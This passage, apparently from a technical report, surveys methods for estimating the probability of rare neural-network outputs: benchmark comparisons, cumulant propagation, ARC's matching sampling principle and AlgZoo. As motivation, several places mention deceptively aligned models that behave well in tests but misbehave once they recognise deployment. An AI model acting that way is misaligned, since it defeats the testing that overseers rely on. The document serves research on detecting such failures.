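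The raw estimates are no more accurate on average than always guessing 10⁻⁷. Every true probability in the benchmark is within a factor of 100 of 10⁻⁷, so this guess would score at most 16.2 at α = 1.5, where lower is better. The best average in the table is 17.3. A tester wouldn't know to guess 10⁻⁷ for a new behaviour, but the comparison shows roughly how large the errors in the estimates are.

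Rerunning the methods doesn't reduce these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran QLD and GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error, measured on a log scale. The rest came from differences between tokens, so a method whose estimate for some token is a thousand times too low will probably be about that far off on every run.

The methods in this comparison also use different amounts of computing time. GA-AMLS takes several times as long as ITGIS or MHIS, but the benchmark's budget counts only runs of the whole model, and GA-AMLS does most of its computation in the final layer. Parulekar and Liu didn't test how much ITGIS or MHIS would improve with the extra time.

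### Errors in the reference values

The "true" probabilities are themselves estimates, with a standard error of 4.8% at p = 10⁻⁷, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 48% at 10⁻⁹.

This noise is too small to matter for most purposes. Even an error of 48% is only about a fifth of an order of magnitude, while the errors of QLD and GA-AMLS have a standard deviation across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The noise matters more when two methods perform similarly, or when a score gives extra weight to the rarest tokens.

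The reference values for the rarest tokens are probably also biased slightly upward. The benchmark includes only tokens with a measured probability of at least 10⁻⁹, which takes at least five hits. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of getting that many, and its reference value would then be at least twice its true probability. Some estimates that look too low for the rarest tokens may therefore be more accurate than they seem.

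Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without tokens with fewer than 20 hits, and again without those with fewer than 50. With these tokens removed, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. Grouping the tokens by number of hits shows why. The table gives losses at α = 1.5 for three of their five groups, with the 1-, 2- and 4-layer models in order.

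| Hits in 2³² samples | Approximate probability | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 139, 108, 95 | 18, 18, 19 |
| 50 to 199 | 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 73, 51, 45 | 16, 21, 12 |
| 2,000 or more | above 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 14, 15, 10 | 13, 89, 31 |

QLD becomes much less accurate as the target gets rarer, while GA-AMLS shows no such trend. The middle row is the most useful evidence because its reference values have a standard error of at most about 14%, and GA-AMLS is still clearly more accurate on all three models. For the most common tokens, QLD is more accurate on two of the three models and uses far less compute.

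### What the benchmark leaves out

The largest model in the benchmark has only four layers and is tiny by current standards. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether the error patterns of GA-AMLS persist in models of modern size, and the same doubt applies to the other methods. The target behaviours are also single tokens under argmax decoding, whereas the failures that worry developers usually unfold over a long answer or a series of actions.

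Testing on prompts with independent tokens may favour importance sampling in particular. ITGIS requires independent tokens, and they make it easy for MHIS to propose new prompts. Words in real prompts depend strongly on each other, so both methods would need changes. Alignment Research Center points out that QLD and Gaussian Logit Difference could be used unchanged, since they work on any distribution that a tester can sample from. Nobody knows whether QLD's independence assumption would be more or less accurate on real text.

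Wu and Hilton chose only target tokens that appeared at least five times in a run of naive sampling, so the benchmark contains no output that random prompts practically never produce. This excludes the cases that motivated activation extrapolation, such as a model that outputs a hash of its input or misbehaves only when it recognises that it is in deployment. It also limits how rare the targets can be, because measuring a probability of 10⁻¹² with a standard error of 48% would take about 4 trillion samples, a thousand times as many as Wu and Hilton used.

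## Can a probability be computed layer by layer without running the network?

In principle, a tester can calculate the probability of a target behaviour without running any prompts. The tester starts with a formula for the input distribution, uses the network's weights to work out how each layer changes it, and reads the probability from the distribution at the output. QLD and GA-AMLS do something similar at the last layer, but they need 65,536 prompts to estimate the distribution of activations there. So far, the full calculation has worked most clearly on networks with random weights.

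### A distribution for every layer

Alignment Research Center described the general framework in September 2024. It treats the model and the judge as one large neural network, which outputs 1 for the target behaviour and 0 otherwise. The tester chooses a family of distributions to describe the activations at each layer, and a rule that turns the distribution at one layer into a distribution at the next. The calculation then has three steps:

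1. Start with the input distribution D, which must belong to the first layer's family.
2. Apply the rule at each layer in turn.
3. Report the probability that the final distribution gives to an output of 1.

Naive sampling is a special case in which the family consists of finite lists of inputs and the rule runs each layer on every input in the list. The resulting probability is exact for that list, but it is 0 if none of its inputs triggers the behaviour. A broader family can assign some probability to triggering inputs that nobody has found.

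For example, suppose the judge flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 particular directions at once. For each direction, the tester finds a feature of the model that makes the representation large and is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

### Gaussian activations

The simplest useful family is the set of multivariate Gaussians. Moment matching calculates the mean and covariance of the next layer's activations, then uses the Gaussian with that mean and covariance. Of all Gaussians, this one is closest to the calculated distribution in KL divergence. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* had already described this algorithm as covariance propagation.

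Multiplying by a matrix causes no error, because it turns one Gaussian into another. The error comes from the activation function, a non-linear function that the network applies to each neuron separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive values unchanged.

If a neuron's input is a standard Gaussian variable, its value after the ReLU has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Moment matching approximates this value's distribution by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which puts about a quarter of its probability below 0, even though the value is never negative. The approximation is worse in the upper tail, where it gives a probability of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ that the value exceeds 3. The neuron's value exceeds 3 exactly when its input does, which has probability 1.35 × 10⁻³, so the estimate is about 320 times too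 low.

The mean and variance can't reveal that the distribution is lopsided. Skewness measures this, and for the rectified neuron it is 1.64, compared with 0 for any Gaussian. A standard correction to the Gaussian tail uses the skewness γ:

Pr[X > x] ≈ Q(t) + (γ/6)(t² − 1) g(t).

Here t is the number of standard deviations from the mean to x, g is the standard Gaussian density, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t. In this case t is 4.46, and the corrected estimate is 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, about 13 times too low. Adding a similar term for the next statistic in the series raises the estimate to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is still about five times too low.

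A single neuron is a hard case for a Gaussian approximation. The next layer's matrix adds up many neurons, and by the central limit theorem such sums are usually close to Gaussian. The sum of 256 independent copies of this neuron has a skewness of only 0.10. But small departures from a Gaussian matter a lot for rare events, and this skewness makes a value 4.46 standard deviations above the mean about 2.5 times as likely as under a Gaussian.

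### Independent features

Another way to go beyond Gaussians is to describe each layer's activations as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed direction multiplied by a random strength, and the strengths are independent. This description can represent features that are usually absent but occasionally strong. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Its strength exceeds 5 with probability 10⁻³, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶.

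Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to find features like these, but they train the autoencoders on sampled activations. If no sample triggers the behaviour, the autoencoder may never learn the features that matter for it. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, show how to fit the features without samples. They break the network into small steps of the form

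f(x) = Ax + w ψ(⟨Ax, u⟩),

where A is a matrix, ψ is a non-linear function, and u and w are vectors. Each step is linear except along the single direction w. An ordinary layer of 256 neurons becomes 256 such steps, one per neuron.

At each step, the algorithm looks for the features that best describe the new activations. Its measure of fit depends on how the activations are distributed along a few directions at a time. Along any direction, the incoming activation is a sum of independent contributions, one from each feature, plus Gaussian noise. The algorithm divides the range of values into bins and adds the contributions one by one, tracking the probability in each bin.

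The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of directions. With 100 bins per direction, tracking one direction along with the non-linear one takes 100², or 10,000, cells, and tracking three along with it takes 100 million. The method is therefore fast only if each feature's strength depends on very few directions, and Christiano and colleagues describe its current applicability as fairly narrow.

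The measure of fit also has the problem that it averages over all inputs. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which could be crucial for predicting a catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical activations, so including it would barely improve the fit. The center wanted a measure that gives more weight to differences that affect the probability of the rare output, but had not worked out what it should be.

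### Tracking cumulants

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Gaussian version and adds the missing corrections. (The lead author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who wrote the thesis and the paper with Hilton.) A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic neural network that alternates matrix multiplications with activation functions. The paper's algorithm takes the weights of a particular MLP and estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs. If the output is always 0 or 1, this average is the probability that it is 1.

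The method, cumulant propagation, keeps a list of cumulants for each layer. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three neurons' deviations from their means, which measures skewness when all three are the same neuron. A fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four deviations, minus the part due to the covariances. All cumulants above the second order are 0 for a Gaussian, so they describe how far the activations differ from a Gaussian. The user picks a maximum order K, and K = 2 is the Gaussian version.

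Cumulants are easy to update at a matrix multiplication. If Z = WX, the third-order cumulants of Z are

κ[Z_a, Z_b, Z_c] = Σ W_ai W_bj W_ck κ[X_i, X_j, X_k],

summed over all i, j and k. The other orders follow the same pattern, with one copy of W for each neuron in the cumulant. This step is exact.

The algorithm has to approximate the activation function, and it does so with a weighted sum of the first few Hermite polynomials. Among polynomials of the same degree, this sum has the smallest mean squared error when the input is Gaussian. The algorithm computes a separate approximation for each neuron, using that neuron's mean and variance. It can then calculate the output's cumulants from the input's cumulants and the polynomials' coefficients.

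For K = 2, the whole algorithm is short:

1. Start with the mean vector μ = 0 and the covariance matrix Σ = I, which describe the Gaussian inputs.
2. At each matrix W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ.
3. For each neuron i, consider a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance Σᵢᵢ. Calculate the average aᵢ of the activation function over this Gaussian, the average bᵢ of its square, and its average slope cᵢ.
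4. Set the neuron's new mean to aᵢ and its new variance to bᵢ − aᵢ². Multiply the covariance of each pair of different neurons i and j by cᵢcⱼ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, apply the final matrix, and report the mean.

With one hidden layer, the answer is exact, because the inputs to the activation function really are Gaussian.

### Why repeated neurons need special treatment

Step 4 treats variances and covariances differently, and the method fails without this distinction. For two Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance after a ReLU is

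c/4 + 0.080c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

In a random network of large width n, two different neurons typically have a covariance c of around 1/√n. At n = 256 this is about 1/16, and keeping only the first term gives an error of about 2%, which shrinks as the network gets wider. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so c = 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.34 at any width.

The same problem affects every cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues solve it by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. In step 4, for example, the average of the squared activation gives the variance directly. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number that summarises the cumulants of the next order (for K = 1, the sum of the variances).

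When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the mean squared error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work, says that cumulant propagation dates from 2022 but that these adjustments are new and essential for accuracy.

### How the running time compares with sampling

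Naive sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to bring the mean squared error down to ε². Each run takes about n² operations, because the weight matrices have n² entries, so the total time is of order n²/ε².

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about cumulant propagation in networks with independent Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. Under the first theorem, the basic algorithm, like sampling, takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε², where n is the network's width and the error is averaged over the random weights. The theorem allows ε to shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Under the second theorem, a more compact version reaches the same error in time of order n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². This makes it faster than sampling by a factor of n.

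These running times come from a trade-off between error and computation. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ and takes the basic algorithm about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Sampling would need nᴷ⁺² operations to match that error, which is n times as many. The first theorem guarantees only that the algorithm matches sampling's running time, because K must be a whole number. If the target error is just below 1/n², for instance, K = 2 isn't enough, and K = 3 takes n⁴ operations, the same as sampling.

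The compact version saves another factor of n when K is at least 3. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 256³, or about 17 million, entries. The table's structure lets the algorithm store it in factored form, with a number of entries proportional to n², and the algorithm can preserve this structure from layer to layer. The compact version gives the same answer as the basic version with less computation.

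ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover it. Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to other activation functions. They used ReLU in most of their experiments and got similar results with GELU and tanh.

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs to find the true averages. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a program.

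With two hidden layers, the compact versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of FLOPs. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the methods started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spaces its sample points more evenly than random draws, improved on naive sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

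The advantage disappears with depth because each layer's approximation errors feed into the next. The mean squared error grows roughly as Lᴷ in deep networks, where L is the number of hidden layers. At K = 4, going from four layers to eight multiplies the error by about 16 and the compact version's computation by nearly 4. Sampling's error stays the same and its computation roughly doubles. Relative to sampling, the combined loss is about 30-fold, which cancels most or all of the advantage at four layers. The theorems guarantee that a wide enough network would restore the advantage, but they don't give the required width.

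The method also generally did less well in running time than its FLOP counts suggest. It still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but Alignment Research Center says it often lost. Most of the time went on a small share of the operations, which ran inefficiently in Python, and the code repeated calculations that the FLOP counts left out. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to close most of this gap.

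### Deeper networks

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on these results and acknowledged that the center's methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The first prize round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

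A first-round entry, described in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), combined Gaussian-style updates with learned corrections and ran no samples through the network at test time. Its mean squared error was about four times that of quasi-Monte Carlo with the same number of FLOPs.

Pepper then supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, and the error fell to about a fifth of quasi-Monte Carlo's. In a separate test, supplying each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants removed almost all of the error from treating the neurons as Gaussian. The formulas for updating the mean therefore work well at this depth, but the accurate statistics they need are hard to get. Carrying the full table of third-order cumulants through the network would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire computing budget.

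### Can a calculation always match sampling?

The failure at large depths could be a flaw in this algorithm or a limit on all such calculations. Researchers at the center believe the algorithm is flawed. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, which holds that any process with a random input has a "mechanistic" estimator at least as good as random sampling. A mechanistic estimator works from the structure of the process instead of running it on examples. Wu and colleagues add that the estimator may need to know how training or selection produced the network's parameters. They call the principle a bold conjecture because it would imply that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without playing any games.

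The center also hoped that a mechanistic estimator could always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The center made the stronger conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the sum of its squared errors finite, which requires the error to fall only slightly faster than 1/N. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) gives estimators that achieve this for several problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

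An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a formal version of the stronger conjecture, and the researchers verified it with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues say it only slightly lowers their confidence in it. But "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, which makes the principle hard to prove or refute. They had hoped to avoid this problem by searching for estimators that strictly beat sampling, but they no longer prioritize that work.

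### A test on rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on low probabilities. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average value of this function is the probability of exceeding 3. They ran the compact algorithm with K = 3, which took about as many FLOPs as running 5,695 samples, and compared it with four baselines:

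- naive sampling
- a Gaussian tail based on the sampled mean and variance, similar to Gaussian Logit Difference
- a corrected tail that also uses the sampled third cumulant
- always answering zero

At a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Naive sampling would have an error of about 1,000%, and always answering zero has an error of 100%. Cumulant propagation outperformed all four baselines down to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Below that, no method was much better than answering zero.

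For probabilities below 1/5,695, the corrected tail came second and the Gaussian tail third. The Gaussian tail did about as well with a mean and variance from sampling as with ones from cumulant propagation, so most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. Adding the third cumulant helped even when it was estimated from samples, and helped more when the algorithm calculated it from the weights.

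A correction that stops at the third cumulant can also be very inaccurate far out in the tail. With a skewness of −0.10, the single-neuron formula gives a negative probability, about −2 × 10⁻⁶, at 4.46 standard deviations. Such errors may be one reason the method stops working at the lowest probabilities.

The baselines didn't include importance sampling or multilevel splitting. Both would be easier to use here than on language models, because the inputs are Gaussian and can change in small steps. The experiment shows that a calculation can estimate probabilities well below 1/n without any examples of the event, but not that it is more accurate than the best sampling methods.

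### Training on the calculated estimate

As with activation extrapolation, the long-term aim is to use the estimate in training. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then train the model to lower it.

As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues tried mechanistic distillation. In distillation, a "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher" network. The teacher here was a random MLP of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs A and B, which depends only on means, variances and a covariance:

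E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Wu and colleagues calculated these by treating the two networks as one network with two separate halves that receive the same input, and running cumulant propagation on it with K = 2. The estimate is differentiable, so they could reduce it by adjusting the student's weights with gradient descent.

They compared this with ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the loss from a batch of random samples at each step. With 36 samples per batch, the two methods used a similar number of FLOPs per step, and both trained the student for 256 steps. Mechanistic distillation worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary distillation. The loss depends on ordinary inputs rather than a rare event, so this experiment tests training on a calculated loss in general.

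Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shortfall. First, the algorithm's accuracy guarantees apply to random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. Second, the calculated loss has no random noise but is slightly biased, and the bias can push the weights in a similar direction at every step. Sampling errors are independent across batches, so they partly cancel over many steps.

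## What stops layer-by-layer estimates from working on trained networks?

Cumulant propagation describes each layer with a few simple statistics. This works for wide networks with random weights, but training can make other statistics decisive. AIcrowd, which helped run the 2026 estimation contest on random networks, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Why random weights are the easy case

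In a wide network with random weights, each neuron's input is nearly Gaussian because the weights are independent, and the low-order cumulants capture most of the remaining difference. Training adjusts the weights together to produce particular outputs. The Alignment Research Center notes that specific higher-order cumulants can then become much more important.

Suppose training produces ten neurons whose values are always +1 or −1. Nine of them are independent coin flips, and the tenth is the product of the other nine. Any nine of the ten are independent, so every cumulant up to the ninth order is the same as for ten independent neurons. The product of all ten is always +1, but an estimator that stops at the ninth order would give a product of +1 a probability of one half. A full table of tenth-order cumulants for a layer of 256 neurons would have 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, entries, so the estimator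 needs information about which ones matter.

Low-order statistics can be good enough for some trained networks. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used means and covariances to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. But accuracy on digits depends on common inputs, so this result is only weak evidence that such statistics are good enough for rare outputs.

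### A bit that the network computes twice

The Alignment Research Center calls its own layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed in its 2024 post on tail risk. It gives two counterexamples, one against describing the layers separately and one against describing them all together.

For the first, let h be a pseudorandom function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no pattern that the estimator can detect. The network has two layers:

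1. The first layer takes an input x and outputs both x and y = h(x).
2. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y.

This network always outputs 1, but the estimator gives that output a probability of 0.5. It can't represent the relationship between x and h(x), so its description of the first layer treats y as a coin flip independent of x. At the second layer, it treats h(x) as another independent coin flip, and two such flips match half the time.

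The error can be much larger. If a network outputs 1 only when 30 such comparisons succeed, each with a different function, the estimate is 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹, but the true probability is still 1. The estimate can also be too high. If a network outputs 1 only when h(x) and y differ, the true probability is 0, but the estimate is again 0.5.

The estimator gives the wrong answer because its description of each layer leaves out how the network computed the activations. To be correct, it would have to detect that both layers compute the same bit and treat that bit as a single coin flip. The center concludes that an estimator must model the activations of all the layers together.

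### One hidden input among N

Modelling all the layers together creates a different problem. In a real run, the activations are consistent, meaning that each layer's activations follow from those of the layer before. The estimator's distribution can either include or exclude inconsistent sets of activations.

Including activations that no real input produces causes errors if the network checks its own work. Every real input passes such a check, but the estimator would calculate some chance of failure. If the output depends on the check, the estimate could be arbitrarily far from the truth.

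If every set of activations in the distribution comes from a possible input, the estimate is the exact probability of the behaviour under some distribution of inputs. It can therefore be above zero only if that distribution includes an input that triggers the behaviour.

Consider a random function on N inputs that has a one-half chance of always returning 0 and otherwise returns 1 on a single input. Suppose no feasible computation can tell which kind it is. The probability that it returns 1 on a uniformly random input is either 0 or 1/N, so a reasonable estimate is the average, 1/(2N), or about 4 × 10⁻³¹ for 100-bit inputs. An estimator limited to consistent activations can't find the triggering input, so it generally has to return zero, as naive sampling would.

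The center suggests working with statistics that may not belong to any possible distribution, as long as nobody has found the contradiction. For example, three quantities might each be +1 or −1, with mean 0 and a covariance of −0.5 between each pair. Any two of them could have these statistics, but all three can't, because their sum would have a variance of 0 and so always equal 0, and the sum of three odd numbers is always odd. Cumulant propagation already does something similar when it stops at the third order, because no distribution has nonzero third-order cumulants while all its higher-order cumulants are zero.

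### Accurate estimation is computationally hard

Every method faces the obstacle that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary function is at least NP-hard, even if the function is quick to compute. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

One of these problems is 3-SAT. It concerns logical formulas such as

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

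Each bracket is a clause, and the problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In this example, 20 of the 32 assignments do, so a random assignment succeeds with probability 0.625. Each clause is true with probability 7/8, so treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)³, or about 0.67. This is slightly too high because no assignment makes two of these clauses false at once.

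If a 3-SAT formula has 100 variables, the probability p that a random assignment satisfies it is 0 when the formula has no solution and 2⁻¹⁰⁰ when it has exactly one. An estimator that was always accurate to within a factor of two would have to tell these cases apart, and so would solve 3-SAT. Sampling can estimate p with small absolute error, but not with the small relative error that matters when p is tiny.

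The center replies that an estimator only has to use the information that was available to the training process, so it doesn't have to work for every function. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a formula with C clauses of three variables each. If the "nots" in the formula are random, the average probability over all such formulas is exactly (7/8)ᶜ, which is a sensible estimate. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, this estimate could be far too low. But in that case training, which is an efficient process, had the information needed for a better estimate.

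The estimate may not need to be very accurate either. The center argues that a benign model would almost never take a complex catastrophic action by chance, while a deceptively aligned model would occasionally choose one by mistake during testing. Even a rough estimate could detect a difference that large.

This reply seems reasonable as a goal. It shows that the training process contains the necessary information, but not that anyone can extract it and turn it into a probability.

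### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle, the conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well as sampling, makes this goal more precise. As Neyman and colleagues state it, any type of network M has an estimator that takes the weights θ, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of the network's structure. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ. The estimator has to meet three conditions:

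- Its running time is at most proportional to the time needed to run M on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M's output, which is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic, which loosely means that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

The last condition can make a mechanistic estimator disagree with sampling. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 inputs sampled from the 2ⁿ possible ones all produce 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would report 100/2ⁿ unless π gave a structural reason for the other inputs to produce 1. This strictness is useful against deceptive alignment, where good behaviour in tests is no evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

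The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation π could contain the answer. Neyman and colleagues close it by giving the network a second input, c, and requiring a low average error over random values of c. π can't depend on c and is too short to list the answer for every value of c.

The argument for the principle is that if sampling does better than a calculation, the calculation must have missed some structure, which the explanation π can include. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 about 49% of the time, but a simple calculation gives 50%. The calculation may have treated parts of the circuit as independent when they share inputs. For example, "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true with probability 1/8, but treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16. In that case, π would identify the shared input.

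Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and about 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. The explanation would name the ten bits, and the estimator could run the circuit on every setting. If it had time to run only 512 of them, it would assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error would be about half that of an estimate from 512 random samples.

In cases like this, a calculation beats sampling only slightly, so the principle is only that a calculation can match sampling. Neyman and colleagues expect a method that matches sampling in every case to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these networks have more structure to exploit. This is plausible but unproven, and the examples are much simpler than a language model.

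### Getting the explanation from training

Because an explanation is of little use unless it can be found, Neyman and colleagues propose a "train and explain" version of the principle. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that follows training and builds π as the weights change, in time at most proportional to the training time. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the computation, which they consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

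Layer-by-layer estimates may need more information than the finished weights provide. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. However, someone who watched the network train could record each piece of structure as it appeared.

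Nobody knows what form the explanation, or advice, should take. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. The center similarly suggests that the advice could specify a new probability distribution under which the trained weights would be a typical draw. An estimator designed for random weights might then work after some adaptation.

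Neyman and colleagues suggest finding this structure through compression. The explanation would be a shorter program that can quickly reconstruct the network, and the estimator would analyse that program instead of the network. They hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the network compressible.

The center has since acknowledged a problem with this idea. A network could start by running its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The important structure might then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights wouldn't reveal it.

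Winer describes this part of the research as half-baked and says the center does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Networks with a trained second layer

The center's first serious attempt at trained weights used a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, the second layer's weights are trained, and the network applies an activation function to its single output. Cumulant propagation is unreliable on this network because the trained weights can make the high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones.

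Neyman and colleagues instead approximate the value just before the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. They put the coefficients of the degree-d terms into a table with d dimensions. An infinite sum of products of these tables gives the value's cumulants, and they can calculate the average output from those cumulants.

The tables are the advice, and they fit within the permitted length as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. Neyman and colleagues believe that an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. When they reported on the work in 2025, the infinite sum was still unsolved. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. Otherwise, the algorithm needs a quick way to find the terms that are small enough to ignore. They called the work substantial progress, but said that the setting was narrow and that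 the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The center has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of random numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second largest. The estimator must calculate a network's accuracy from its weights.

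| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best calculation from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The researchers solved the smallest network by dividing its possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the difference between its two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the coefficients are positive. The network is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, it would be right if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. This mismatch slightly rotates the line where the network changes its answer, which gives an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

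For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. This approach doesn't extend to much larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The researchers worked out roughly what five of the 432-parameter network's 16 hidden neurons compute. One, for instance, tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the latest. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have too many strong connections to analyse this way, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches more complex neurons, so the researchers can't use what they understand to estimate the network's accuracy well.

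The center says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, even though the network is tiny and the quantity being estimated is an accuracy of 95.3%, which sampling measures easily.

Little had changed by the summer of 2026. In a discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the center's returning executive director, wrote that the center still couldn't fully explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One commenter reported calculating the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, but kept the code private and didn't give the comparison of error against computing time that the center asks for in its challenge.

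Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that the explanation can be found without much more difficulty than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving the center's most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

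### Real inputs and long answers

The distribution of a language model's inputs also has no known formula. Winer proposes fitting a distribution to sampled inputs, then calculating how the network responds to it. He argues that this is safer than judging the network by samples of its behaviour, because training may have shaped the network to look good, but the input data hasn't been shaped that way unless somebody has tampered with it.

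For example, suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean. The average of 100 samples estimates the mean with a standard error of 0.1. If the true mean is 0, an error of that size changes the estimated chance of exceeding 5 by a factor of about 1.7, whereas counting how many of the samples exceed 5 would almost certainly give an estimate of zero. But this calculation requires the inputs to be Gaussian, and nobody has a comparably simple description of real prompts.

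Long answers are a further difficulty. A reader of the center's 2024 post objected that methods for a single forward pass (one run through the layers) might not extend to a model that reasons in text. The reader was concerned with a judge that thinks at length before deciding whether an action is catastrophic. Useful reasoning would raise possible dangers before dismissing them, so the estimator would have to establish that the judge always concludes there is no catastrophe. Choosing the token with the highest logit at each step also makes the calculation harder, because a tiny change in the logits can switch the token and alter everything after it.

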